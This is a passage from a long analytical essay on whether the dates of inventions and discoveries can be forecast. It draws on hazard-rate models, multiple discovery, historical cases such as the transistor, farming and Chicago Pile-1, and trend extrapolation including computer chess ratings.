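| 10% | Assumed for an important idea | 12% | 7 |

All of these delays depend on a constant hazard rate, an assumption Clancy flags as doubtful. A missed discovery may become easier to make as the field fills in the knowledge around it. If the rate starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point each year, the chance that the idea is still unfound after 20 years is 8%, compared with 67% if the rate stays at 2%. The rate may also fall as the field moves on to other problems. If it starts at 3% and falls by a tenth of its value every year, there is a 74% chance that nobody ever finds the idea. Eventual discovery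 is certain only if the rate doesn't fall too quickly.

Quite different histories can also produce the same figure for 20 years. A rate of zero for fifteen years followed by 40% a year for five leaves an 8% chance that the idea is still unfound, just as the steadily rising rate does. Anyone trying to date the discovery would want to know which of these was happening, but they can't learn that from a record of how often scientists duplicate each other's projects.

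More direct evidence would come from two groups of scientists who could not read each other's work. Clancy discusses two partial cases. In one, during the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to work from the other side fell by 85% from its pre-war level. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they grew less alike each year until the war ended. So the two groups were moving to different topics, although similar titles are only a rough sign of similar discoveries.

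The Cold War lasted much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he found that they had done a great deal of work on such problems. We can't estimate a rate of rediscovery from one case, but we can calculate what a given rate would imply. If each side independently rediscovered 2.5% of the results it was missing each year, with complete isolation from 1950 to 1990 and a steady flow of new results, about 63% of the results found on one side in that period would still have been missing on the other in 1990.

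The isolation was never complete, and after it ended, the total number of mathematics papers and citations to them changed little. Clancy suggests that this may be because the most important ideas had crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or because both sides had found them independently. He proposes looking for American equivalents of the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West, which would test his assumption that important ideas have a higher hazard rate.

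### Several teams on one problem

The hazard rate of a discovery depends on how many people are trying to make it. Suppose n teams work independently on a problem that has become solvable, and each has a constant hazard rate h. The probability that a particular team has not succeeded by time t is e^(−ht), so the probability that all n have failed is e^(−nht). The average wait for the first success is the area under that curve:

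mean wait to the first success = 1/(nh)

After the first success, n − 1 teams remain. With a constant hazard rate, a team that has worked for years without success is no closer to it than when it began, so we can restart the clock and apply the same formula to the remaining teams:

mean gap from the first success to the second = 1/((n − 1)h)

Five teams, each with a success rate of 10% a year, would wait two years on average for the first success and another two and a half for the second. If one team drops out at the start, as when an AI laboratory pauses, the mean wait for the first success rises from 1/(nh) to 1/((n − 1)h) under the same formulas.

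Merton asked how much duplication science should fund. He suggested finding the point at which one more independent effort would hardly raise the chance of a solution, but had no way to calculate it. If each team has a 10% chance per year, one team has a 41% chance of solving the problem within five years, two have 65%, five have 93% and ten have 99.5%. On these numbers, the first few extra teams help much more than the last five. In practice, we rarely know how many teams are working on a problem, and we know each team's yearly chance even less often. The teams may also fail for the same reason, as Bell Labs and the German radar group did in 1945. A third group working from the same theory would probably have failed too.

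According to the two formulas, the average gap is n/(n − 1) times the average wait, so it is twice as long as the wait with two teams and only a little longer with many. After the event, a short gap therefore suggests that success came soon after it became possible. Bell Labs and the Paris team made their point-contact transistors about six months apart. If they were the only two teams, and both could have succeeded from the same date, the best estimate is that Bell succeeded about three months after that date.

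This estimate is very weak because it uses a single gap. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from seven weeks to nearly 20 years. Longer gaps also go unrecorded when rivals hear of a success and stop working. If they always do so within a year, every recorded gap will be shorter than a year, even if the second team would have needed another thirty years. Short gaps in modern science may therefore partly reflect fast publication. Estimates from gaps are more reliable when the first team keeps its result secret for a long time, or when a historian can show that the second team was already close to success.

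Even with a perfect measurement of the gap between the first two successes, we could not work out from the gap alone when the discovery became possible. If it became possible at date A, the first success came T₁ later, and the second came a further T₂ after that, then the two successes fall at A + T₁ and A + T₁ + T₂. The gap between them is T₂, which does not depend on A. Five teams that each succeed at a rate of 10% a year will have an average gap of two and a half years whether the problem became solvable in 1850 or in 1950. A historian who knows the date of the first success can use the gap to estimate how much earlier A was, but a forecaster cannot, because the date and the gap become known only after the discovery.

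The gap between two discoveries doesn't depend on how many years of effort preceded the first. Eight years passed between Shockley's note of 1939 and Bell's working transistor, and a team in Paris succeeded six months after Bell. That six-month gap would be the same if Bell's transistor had taken eighty years. Somebody who knew in 1940 that two teams would succeed within six months of each other still wouldn't have known in which decade they would do it.

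### Whether major inventions came at random

Even if the dates of individual discoveries are hard to foresee, the dates of major inventions as a group might follow a pattern. Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2020), in *Patterns of Innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, looked for one in the 13,070 patents granted in England between 1700 and 1850. They wanted to test the economic historian Joel Mokyr's distinction between macroinventions, radical new ideas without clear precedent, and microinventions, small steps that improve existing techniques. Mokyr thought macroinventions came largely from lucky discoveries and did not respond to economic forces.

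The team identified macroinventions by scoring each patent on how often the engineering and legal literature of the time mentioned it, how many of ten modern reference works on the history of technology mention it, and how many of nine biographical sources mention its inventor. They adjusted the scores for differences between decades and industries, combined them, and took the top 0.5%, or about 65 patents. James Watt's separate condenser for the steam engine ranked first.

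They then tested whether the yearly numbers of inventions fitted a Poisson process, in which each invention arrives independently of the others and the variance of the yearly count equals its mean, μ. If inventions cluster, busy years and quiet years are both more common than chance would produce, and the variance is larger. The team wrote the variance as μ(1 + αμ) and tested whether α was zero, after allowing for gradual changes in the rate.

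The researchers found no sign of clustering among macroinventions. Microinventions did cluster, and their growth rose and fell with the economy. The researchers concluded that luck played a large part in when macroinventions appeared. They got the same result when they used the top 1% of patents or the top hundred.

Clustering is much harder to detect among macroinventions than among microinventions because macroinventions are so much rarer, at about 0.43 a year compared with 86. If the dispersion parameter α were 0.5 for both, the variance for microinventions would be 44 times the mean, which is easy to detect, but the variance for macroinventions would be only 1.2 times the mean. The test could easily fail to detect moderate clustering among the 65 macroinvention patents.

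A series of events can also look random even if each event is predictable. Buses from a hundred routes that keep separate timetables will arrive at a busy stop almost at random, even if each one is punctual. Similarly, a specialist might have foreseen the dates of the flying shuttle, the separate condenser and the electric telegraph, and the combined list could still have looked like chance. The patent evidence counts against the idea that major inventions arrive in waves, but it can't show whether an expert could have dated any particular one.

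Other studies do find such a rhythm. Nuvolari and colleagues note that Silverberg and Verspagen found clustering among radical innovations in different data, from the second half of the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth. Khan and Sokoloff found that the patenting of 160 great American inventors followed the business cycle. The English result may therefore not hold for later periods, when organised research and larger markets might have given inventors more reason to work on the same things at the same time.

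If major inventions did arrive at random, at an average of 0.43 a year, the chance of at least one in any ten years would be almost 99%. But a forecaster couldn't say which invention it would be, and a long quiet spell wouldn't mean that one was due.

The timing of microinventions is a little more predictable, since they tended to follow macroinventions. By 1800, over half of the macroinventions of the whole period had appeared, but only 16% of the microinventions. The link with the economy is weaker. The correlation between yearly growth in microinventions and changes in national output was 0.17 for the whole period and 0.43 after 1800, so even in the later years the economy accounted for less than a fifth of the variation.

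## Why discoveries cluster and whether failed attempts announce success

Independent inventors tend to succeed within a few years of each other when something changes for all of them at about the same time. A missing component may become available, a need may become urgent, many people may draw on the same body of knowledge and pursue similar ideas, or an outside condition such as the climate may shift. A forecaster who could foresee such a change would have some basis for predicting the date of the invention.

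### New components and pressing needs

A new component can let several inventors succeed at about the same time, as purer germanium did for the two transistor teams. A broader discovery can do the same for many inventions at once. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter observes that once people began to understand electricity, many thought of using it to send signals, drive machines and give light. The steam engine likewise gave many people the idea of a steam-driven vehicle.

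A shared need also leads many people to work on the same problem. Miners' lamps caused fires, so several people designed safety lamps, and the smoke from gunpowder led many chemists to look for smokeless powders. But need alone is a poor guide to when an invention will arrive, since people have wanted to cure most diseases for as long as they have had them. It affects timing mainly when everything else the invention requires is already in place. In another article, *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, excerpted at length by (Roughly) Daily, Potter suggests that Elisha Otis's safety brake for elevators had to wait until elevators were in demand, and barbed wire until ranchers wanted to enclose very large areas of land.

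### Shared knowledge and the conservation of energy

The best-known study of a cluster caused by shared knowledge is Thomas Kuhn's 1959 paper on the conservation of energy, the principle that energy changes form but its total stays the same. Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, named twelve "pioneers" who had each grasped an essential part of it. Kipnis (2014) quotes his list in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*. Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz announced the general principle, with numerical applications, between 1842 and 1847, and Kuhn thought that only Helmholtz knew of the others' work. Four more, from Sadi Carnot before 1832 to Gustave Hirn in 1854, calculated how much mechanical work a given quantity of heat is equivalent to. The other four, including Michael Faraday, wrote between 1837 and 1844 that a single "force"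 appears as heat, electricity or motion and cannot be created or destroyed.

Kuhn wanted to know why this happened specifically between 1830 and 1850. He pointed to three things many European scientists had in common: they knew of many processes that convert one natural power into another, they were concerned with engines, and some held to *Naturphilosophie*, a German school of thought that regarded nature as a unity.

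Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, show how conversions of one power into another could lead to the principle of energy conservation. By Humphry Davy's account, the battery of 1800 turned chemical action into electricity. Hans Christian Oersted found in 1820 that a current moves a magnetised needle, and Faraday later used a moving magnet to produce a current. In the 1840s William Grove linked several conversions for a London audience. Light fell on a photographic plate and set off a chemical reaction. The reaction drove a current that moved one needle by magnetism and another by heat. Anyone who saw such a chain might ask how much of one power it takes to produce a given amount of another. Joule came to the same question because he wanted to know how much work his electric motors did for the zinc their batteries consumed.

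*Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019) recounts how later historians rejected much of this explanation. Peter Heimann showed that physicists already knew of many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century. Knowledge they had held for fifty years can't explain why the discoveries clustered in the 1840s. Other historians examined the main contributors and found no important one with a real connection to *Naturphilosophie*. The concern with engines has held up better as an explanation, but it mattered to Joule and not to Helmholtz.

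Historians also doubt that the pioneers all discovered the same thing. Yehuda Elkana argued that a British group studied the efficiency of conversions while a mostly German group studied animal heat and philosophical questions, and that the two reached different results. Kenneth Caneva concluded that Colding had no concept of energy. The twelve also look less independent. *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, expands the list to twenty people and reports that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845, in particular, reached many more readers than historians had thought.

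This difficulty is common to clusters that come from shared knowledge, because people learn about the same problem and about each other's ideas through the same journals and meetings. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, tried to separate the two effects among engineers who write the technical standards for mobile phones. They had records of 77 meetings of one working group between 1999 and 2010, with 939 participants from 53 firms. For pairs of patents from different firms, they checked whether both followed the same meeting, so that the inventors had the same documents, and whether the inventors had attended it together. Both raised the chance that the two inventions were similar, but attending together raised it more, by a factor of up to about five. Part of this may be because engineers who already work on the same problem go to the same meetings.

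### The separate origins of farming

The evidence for independence is much stronger for farming, because its origins were far apart. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, count about ten independent origins, seven of them fairly well understood. Each centre began with its own local species, and none had farming neighbours when it started. In eastern North America, for example, people began cultivating sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder and a native squash around 6,000 years ago, and Mexican maize did not arrive until 4,000 years later. Other estimates are higher, with at least eleven centres in *Let's go fishing* and up to nineteen in *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance on agriculture*.

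All of these origins fall within the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,600 years ago. Richerson and colleagues explain this by climate. Ice cores show that during the last ice age temperatures often swung sharply within a decade or two. The air was also drier and held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, so plants grew less. Weather still destroys roughly a tenth of a country's crops. If ice-age swings exceeded modern ones by the same proportion at farming latitudes as in Greenland, a farmer would have had crippling losses in more years than not. Even in the Near East, the fastest case, the move from hunting and gathering to settled farming villages took about 4,000 years, and no period of favorable climate in the ice age lasted that long. Once the climate settled, groups that got more food from their land grew in number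 and displaced those that got less, which in the long run made farming compulsory almost everywhere it was possible.

The main rival explanation was that population had slowly built up until people had to farm. Richerson and colleagues answer it with the standard equation for growth towards a limit. If a population starts at a fraction z₀ of the number its land can support and grows at a maximum rate r, the time it takes to reach a fraction z is

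T = (1/r) × ln[ z(1 − z₀) / (z₀(1 − z)) ]

At r = 1% a year, a population grows from 1% to 99% of the limit in about 920 years. People with modern abilities had lived through some 30,000 years of the ice age, so they must have felt population pressure many times before anyone farmed. Like the conversion processes in Kuhn's account, that pressure existed too early to explain why farming began when it did.

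The climate argument also has critics. *Human-Plant Coevolution* objects to any single explanation, including climate, for developments that began in such different circumstances. *Let's go fishing* reports that specialists still have no agreed explanation, and that new finds push the cultivation of wild cereals back into the late ice age. If those finds hold up, "impossible" is too strong for the first steps, although Richerson and colleagues already accept that ice-age people gathered wild grasses when they could. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* proposes a different climate theory, based on seasonality.

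Even if Richerson and colleagues are right, a climate change that affected the whole world at once produced only a very loose cluster. Farming began in the Near East soon after the ice age ended, but more than 5,000 years later in eastern North America, and California and Australia had none until Europeans arrived. Even in one place the start is hard to date, because domestication could take up to 2,000 years, according to *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture*. The cluster is still striking compared with the tens of thousands of years in which nobody farmed, but someone who understood the climate perfectly 11,600 years ago couldn't have predicted in which millennium people in a given region would start to farm.

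### The last prerequisite sets the earliest date

An invention becomes possible when the last of its prerequisites arrives. If the prerequisites arrive at dates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the earliest possible date is

E = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Suppose a machine needs a theory published in 1840, an alloy first sold in 1865 and a pump that appears in 1885. The earliest date is 1885, and it would still be 1885 if the theory had come twenty years sooner. Leaving a prerequisite off the list can make the estimate of E too early but never too late. For example, suppose the machine also needs an insulating material that nobody listed. The omission doesn't change the estimate if chemists first make the material in 1870, but if they first make it in 1905, the estimate is twenty years too early.

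The arrival dates of the prerequisites are uncertain in advance. Suppose a forecaster in year 0 thinks that each of the three is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 30 years, independently of the others. The probability that all three have arrived by year t is then (t/30)³. Each has a 50% chance of arriving by year 15, but the chance that all three have arrived by then is 12.5%. The table shows two ways to add a fourth prerequisite.

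| What the machine needs | Even chance that it is possible | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The three listed prerequisites | Year 24 | Year 29 |
| A fourth, also due within 30 years | Year 25 | Year 29 |
| A fourth, due at any time within 60 years | Year 30 | Year 54 |

Adding a fourth prerequisite hardly changes the answer if it is much like the others, but changes it a lot if it is slower. In the slower case, a forecaster who knew only the first three would have been certain that the machine would be possible by year 30, when the true chance was one half.

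Inventors rarely know in advance that they have identified everything their invention needs. The essay *Adjacent Possible* compares invention to exploring a palace where each new room has doors to more rooms, and warns that people who use this metaphor won't always know everything their project depends on. It gives the example of the picture phone, which Bell Labs developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The technical parts existed, but consumers didn't take up video calls for another forty or fifty years, until laptops and phones had built-in cameras.

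The aircraft is the classic case of an inventor correctly identifying a missing prerequisite. According to the technology analyst Evans, in *Not even wrong*, Hiram Maxim wrote that by the late nineteenth century he had everything about flight working except the engine. He couldn't build a steam engine with enough power for its weight, a problem the internal combustion engine later solved. Maxim knew what he lacked but couldn't predict when he would get it, because the solution was a different kind of engine from the one he was working on. Evans does not count hoping for something new as a plan when no one knows what it will be or when it will come.

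Maxim's list was probably too short as well. The Wright brothers flew gliders from 1900 to 1902 to learn how to balance and steer, and only then added an engine. An engine light enough for flight would not by itself have given Maxim an aircraft that a pilot could control. The Wrights did not know how close they were either. In 1901, Wilbur guessed that flight was fifty years away.

### Inventions that came late

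Even a complete list of prerequisites gives only the earliest date an invention could appear, and some inventions came much later. John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733. It let a weaver send the thread across a wide loom by jerking a cord instead of passing it through by hand. The device was mostly wood and cord, which weavers had used for thousands of years.

To see how common such delays are, Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each major invention on his list first became possible. Claude gave dates for 166. For 64%, the earliest plausible date was no more than 50 years before the actual one. For 18%, the gap was over a century, and for eight inventions it was over a thousand years. Claude also estimated when each invention would have become straightforward to make. All 60 inventions from after 1900 appeared within 50 years of that estimate, and three quarters within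 ten.

Potter calls these an AI's best guesses and doesn't vouch for their accuracy. The waits are probably too short, because the list can't include inventions that have long been possible but that nobody has made yet. Hindsight may also affect the guesses, because Claude knew each invention's actual date when it estimated how early someone could have made it.

Some of the long delays are only apparent. The dandy horse, a two-wheeled wooden forerunner of the bicycle that the rider pushed along with his feet, could have been built in antiquity, but it was not much use for transport, and a practical bicycle needed later nineteenth-century manufacturing methods. In Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford, who once wrote a popular essay asking why the bicycle took so long, says that it no longer surprises him. He counts a delay only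 from the point when an invention is both technically possible and able to find buyers at a price they will pay. After that, he expects a wait of many years for a recent invention, several decades in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries before then. The wait depends on how many people do research, how fast they communicate, how large the market is and whether society disapproves. Disapproval may have delayed the flying shuttle, since Crawford notes that people in the 1600s still frowned on labour-saving devices.

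The laser is harder to judge. It grew out of the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves, which the physicist Charles Townes developed at about the same time as Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, working independently in Moscow. The historian Joan Bromberg found that the maser's scientific and technical ingredients had been available for decades, but something else was probably missing until shortly before the two groups succeeded. If everyone had simply overlooked the idea, it would be odd for two groups to have it within a few years of each other. The skill with microwaves that physicists gained from wartime radar is a good candidate for what was missing. But a historian can make this argument only after both groups have succeeded.

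Potter thinks people could have used both Kay's shuttle and the safety pin much earlier than they did. These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that inventions come when their time is ripe, if "ripe" means that the components exist. If it means that every condition holds, including a market, enough inventors and somebody who has the idea, then the claim is true of every invention, but the only proof that the time was ripe is that the invention appeared. Crawford's model comes close to this second version. He says he can't immediately think of a delay it doesn't explain, and one of his readers objected that it doesn't seem falsifiable.

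The evidence better supports the more modest claim that prerequisites set the earliest date an invention can appear, and that the wait after that date depends on how many people are looking and how hard. If Potter's estimates for the twentieth century are roughly right, that wait has usually been short, so for recent technology most of the difficulty is predicting when the last prerequisite will arrive.

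### Near-successes as a warning

A forecaster who can't list an invention's prerequisites could instead treat a growing number of near-successes as a sign that it is close, but the first attempt can come decades before the invention works. For the mechanical reaper, the gap was 45 years. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at one between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first ran his machine in the United States.

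Waiting for more attempts would not have helped much. Suppose each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and the forecaster starts out regarding every value of that chance as equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the next m attempts also fail is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 30 failures, the next attempt has about a 3% chance of success, and it would take 31 more attempts to reach an even chance. At the historical pace of one attempt every eighteen months, a forecaster in 1830 would have expected to reach that point in the mid-1870s. McCormick's reaper ran in 1831. On these assumptions, each failure makes success look further away, so repeated failures are encouraging only if the later attempts are better than the earlier ones.

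Potter's figure is a total, so it doesn't show whether attempts on the reaper were improving or becoming more frequent. Even a rising count would be ambiguous, because the number of recorded attempts on almost any machine will grow if a country has more engineers, cheaper patents or better archives.

Attempts at an incandescent lamp also began decades before a practical one appeared. Humphry Davy made a strip of platinum glow with a battery in 1802, and Frederick de Moleyns took out a British patent on a lamp in 1841, 38 years before Thomas Edison's practical lamp of 1879. Many of the lamps in between worked but burned out too quickly to be useful, so how long a lamp lasted and why it failed were better signs of progress than the number of attempts. One cause of failure was air left in the bulb, which destroyed the filament. Hermann Sprengel's mercury pump of 1865 could remove much more of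 the air, so someone who understood the problem could have started expecting a practical lamp then, 14 years before Edison's, instead of in 1841. Edison still had to find a suitable filament, and a forecaster in 1865 couldn't have known how long that would take.

Near-successes give the shortest warning when their remaining fault has a known remedy. In Paris, Mataré needed only purer germanium to make sporadic amplification reliable, and he managed it in a few months. The inventors of the Göttingen crystal had no comparable way to make their crystal work faster, and the working transistor that came nine years later was a different device.

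A burst of attempts can look much the same at the time whether or not success is near. Inventors in the 1830s and 1840s built many battery-powered electric motors, and Bowler and Morus describe hopes that such engines would soon drive ships across the Atlantic. In 1849 the United States Congress gave Charles Grafton Page $20,000 to build an electric locomotive that could run between Washington and Baltimore. But electric railways became practical only decades later, when generators replaced batteries as the source of current. Many inventors also tried to build perpetual motion machines, which are physically impossible.

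Evans proposes asking why a crude device should get better. The first Wright aircraft flew only about 200 metres, but nothing in principle stopped it from improving, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The Bell Rocket Belt, which carried one person, flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel a second. A half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes of fuel on the pilot's back, and engineers knew this in 1962. Evans's test rules out the Rocket Belt, but it helps less with devices that could improve in principle but had to wait for something else, as early virtual reality and pocket computers did.

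Measuring how often near-successes lead to success would require a list of promising clusters of attempts, including those that failed. Potter's list omits the failed clusters because it starts with inventions that succeeded. He found no parallel effort for nearly half of those inventions, which means many would have come without this kind of warning.

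## Dating a threshold from a measured trend

A forecaster who can't use near-successes to judge how close an invention is can sometimes measure how far it still has to go. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series forward to the level where the threshold lies. It can date a threshold in advance if three conditions hold: someone is measuring a quantity that tracks progress, the forecaster knows the level at which the change will occur, and whatever drives the quantity keeps working the same way until the quantity reaches that level.

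### The crossing date and its margin of error

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, so the logarithm of their performance rises in a straight line. If the logarithm is x today, the threshold is at L and the yearly rise is g, the time until the crossing is

t = (L − x) / g

Suppose performance has to improve tenfold and g is 0.35, which is growth of about 42% a year. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so the crossing is 2.30 / 0.35 = 6.6 years away.

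Real series are less regular than this. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by g plus a random shock with standard deviation s, and a bad year is never made up later. If the forecaster estimates g from the last m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error T years ahead is

variance = s²(T + T²/m)

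The T in the brackets comes from the shocks, which accumulate year after year. The T²/m comes from the error in the estimate of g, which matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches. The two terms are equal when T = m, so once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, most of the forecast error comes from the error in the estimated growth rate.

With s = 0.15 and m = 10, the variance after 6.6 years is 0.0225 × (6.6 + 4.3), or about 0.245, so the standard deviation is about 0.50. Dividing this by g converts the error in the level into an error in time of about 1.4 years, so the estimate is 6.6 years, give or take about 1.4.

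Farmer and Lafond tested the method on cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For every possible starting year, they estimated the trend from only the previous five yearly changes and compared the forecast with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks carry over, so a year of fast improvement tends to precede another. When the researchers allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

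They also found that technologies that improve faster do so more erratically. On their fitted line, a technology with a g of 0.35 would have an s of about 0.29, so the 0.15 in the example is optimistic. The table applies these findings to the same 6.6-year forecast. Each row includes the allowances from the rows above it.

| Allowance | Margin of error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| The formula above | 1.4 years |
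| The forecaster has to estimate s from the same ten years | 1.6 years |
| Shocks carry over from one year to the next | 2.1 years |
| s is 0.29, as is typical for growth this fast | 4.0 years |

The margin is also asymmetrical, because errors grow over time. Even when s is 0.15, the 95% limits in the third row include the threshold from about year 4 to about year 14.

The true margins are probably a little wider still. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster midway through the record would not have known which ones to drop.

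These margins don't include error in L. In the example, a forecaster who puts the threshold three times too high or too low will be wrong by 3.1 years even if the trend continues perfectly. That error is larger than the margins in the first three rows of the table, and the same problem affects anyone who extrapolates AI systems' time horizons without knowing which task length matters.

### Chicago Pile-1

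The best case for advance dating is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago built from graphite and uranium on a squash court in the autumn of 1942. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, each stray neutron eventually leads to

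1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons in all. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. There is no limit when k reaches 1, and the reaction then sustains itself. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rose as the builders added layers.

Every night the group left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity, A. A would grow without limit as the pile approached the critical size. Because it is hard to extrapolate a curve to infinity, they plotted R²/A instead, where R is the pile's effective radius. In theory, this ratio would fall to zero exactly when k reached 1, as Smyth explains in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account.

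*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the readings. The last column below shows what a forecaster would have predicted from a straight line through each reading and the one in the row above.

| Layers built | R²/A | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 390 | |
| 25 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 47 | 52 | 53 |
| 54 | 9.5 | 55.5 |

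The readings follow a slight curve, so the first two lines reach zero six to nine layers too soon. The last line is almost exactly right, since Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The builders stopped at the 57th. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson took measurements on 1 December, after the last layer was in place. They were certain that the pile would run once someone withdrew the control rods, but they locked the rods and waited for Fermi. The pile ran the next day.

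All three conditions held. The group could measure the quantity every night, they knew from theory which value to look for, and the process stayed the same from layer to layer because they were adding more of the same materials.

Predictions made from theory before the measurements began were much less accurate. Smyth reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for, because earlier experiments had made the materials look slightly worse than they were. The nightly readings predicted the layer at which the pile would become critical. To predict the date, the group also had to know when they would have enough graphite and uranium of very high purity, which the foil readings could not show. Fermi wrote that obtaining these materials was probably the greatest single difficulty of the whole development. The method could not have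 helped in 1939 either, when Fermi himself doubted that a chain reaction was likely. The group could date the threshold precisely only in the last weeks, when they were already building the pile.

### World population and 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years:

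N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. N approaches infinity as t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way.

This is mathematically close to what Fermi's group did. Because the exponent is almost 1, the reciprocal of the population falls in a nearly straight line and reaches zero on the predicted day, much as R²/A fell to zero at the 56th layer. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the shape by arguing that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at keeping its members alive and grows at a faster rate. Their formula gives a yearly growth rate of 0.99 / (2026.87 − t), which is 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 10% by 2017.

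Actual population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, then fell as people in one country after another began to have fewer children. It is now below 1%. The formula predicted about 205 billion people at the start of 2026, when there were about 8.3 billion.

The forecast looked good until the mid-1990s because the world's population had been slightly above the curve since 1960. The growth rate, however, had dropped below the formula's by the late 1970s, so anyone who watched the rate instead of the total would have seen the trend fail more than fifteen years earlier.

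The population estimates were good enough, at least for recent centuries, for the forecast to meet the condition of having a measured quantity, but it failed the other two conditions. A population cannot reach infinity, so the process was certain to change before the date arrived. The 5.5-year margin reflected only how closely the old estimates fitted the curve and did not allow for the chance that the curve would stop applying.

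Ships of the same period as the early telegraph followed a similar curve. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to progress, found that the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had grown faster and faster, on a trend that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Within a decade or two of that date, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for forty years.

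### Computer chess

Chess supplies a much better test, since programmers had a measured quantity and a target that they could actually reach. A chess rating is calculated from results. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 200 points means scoring about 76%. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, shows computers' ratings climbing steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700, the level of the world champion, in 1997. That is about 46 points a year.

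In 1986 David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess, extended the trend in computer ratings from 1967–85 and estimated that computers would reach the world champion's level in 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Whitley 1993), a post to an online chess group, reports this from a book by Levy and Monty Newborn. The book also includes a poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players at a tournament in 1989. Leaving out those who answered "never", the mean was 2005 and the median was about 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, three years after Levy's date and about three years before the poll's median.

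The graph gave a more accurate date than Levy's own judgement, which was 2014 in the 1989 poll. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, had said 2000. By 1993 he had moved his estimate to 2010–2020, because his program could not determine whether an isolated passed pawn was a strength or a weakness. He understood the problem well, but machines became good enough to win without a general solution to it. A forecaster who knows in detail what is still missing can be too pessimistic if improvements elsewhere make up for it.

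The team that went on to build Deep Blue extrapolated from computing speed rather than from the date. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) explain in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that programmers in the 1970s found that every extra half-move of search added about 200 rating points. Each extra half-move requires examining about six times as many positions. Deep Thought, the team's machine at the time, was rated 2552, and they expected its successor to be more than a thousand times faster and to play its first game in 1992. A thousandfold increase in speed allows nearly four more half-moves, which add about 770 points, so the rule implied a rating above 3300. They wrote that the new machine "might well" be stronger than Kasparov or anyone else in history.

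It took five years longer than that, and the rule overestimated how much faster search would raise the rating. Deep Blue in 1997 examined about 200 million positions a second, compared with Deep Thought's 750,000. By the same arithmetic, its rating should have been nearly 3200, almost 400 points above Kasparov's, and it should have scored more than five of the six points in the match. It won 3½ to 2½. The straight line against time was more accurate than the one against search depth, even though search depth was supposed to cause the improvement.

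Whether chess computers became superhuman in 1997 depends on the threshold. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the change to Deep Blue's match that year. But a six-game match doesn't prove that the winner is the better player, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, also from AI Impacts, cites Swedish Chess Computer Association ratings in which the best machine passed the best human only in 2006. The association tests programs on standard hardware, and Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine. Levy's forecast was therefore three years early for the strongest machine in the world and twelve years early for a program that ordinary players could run.

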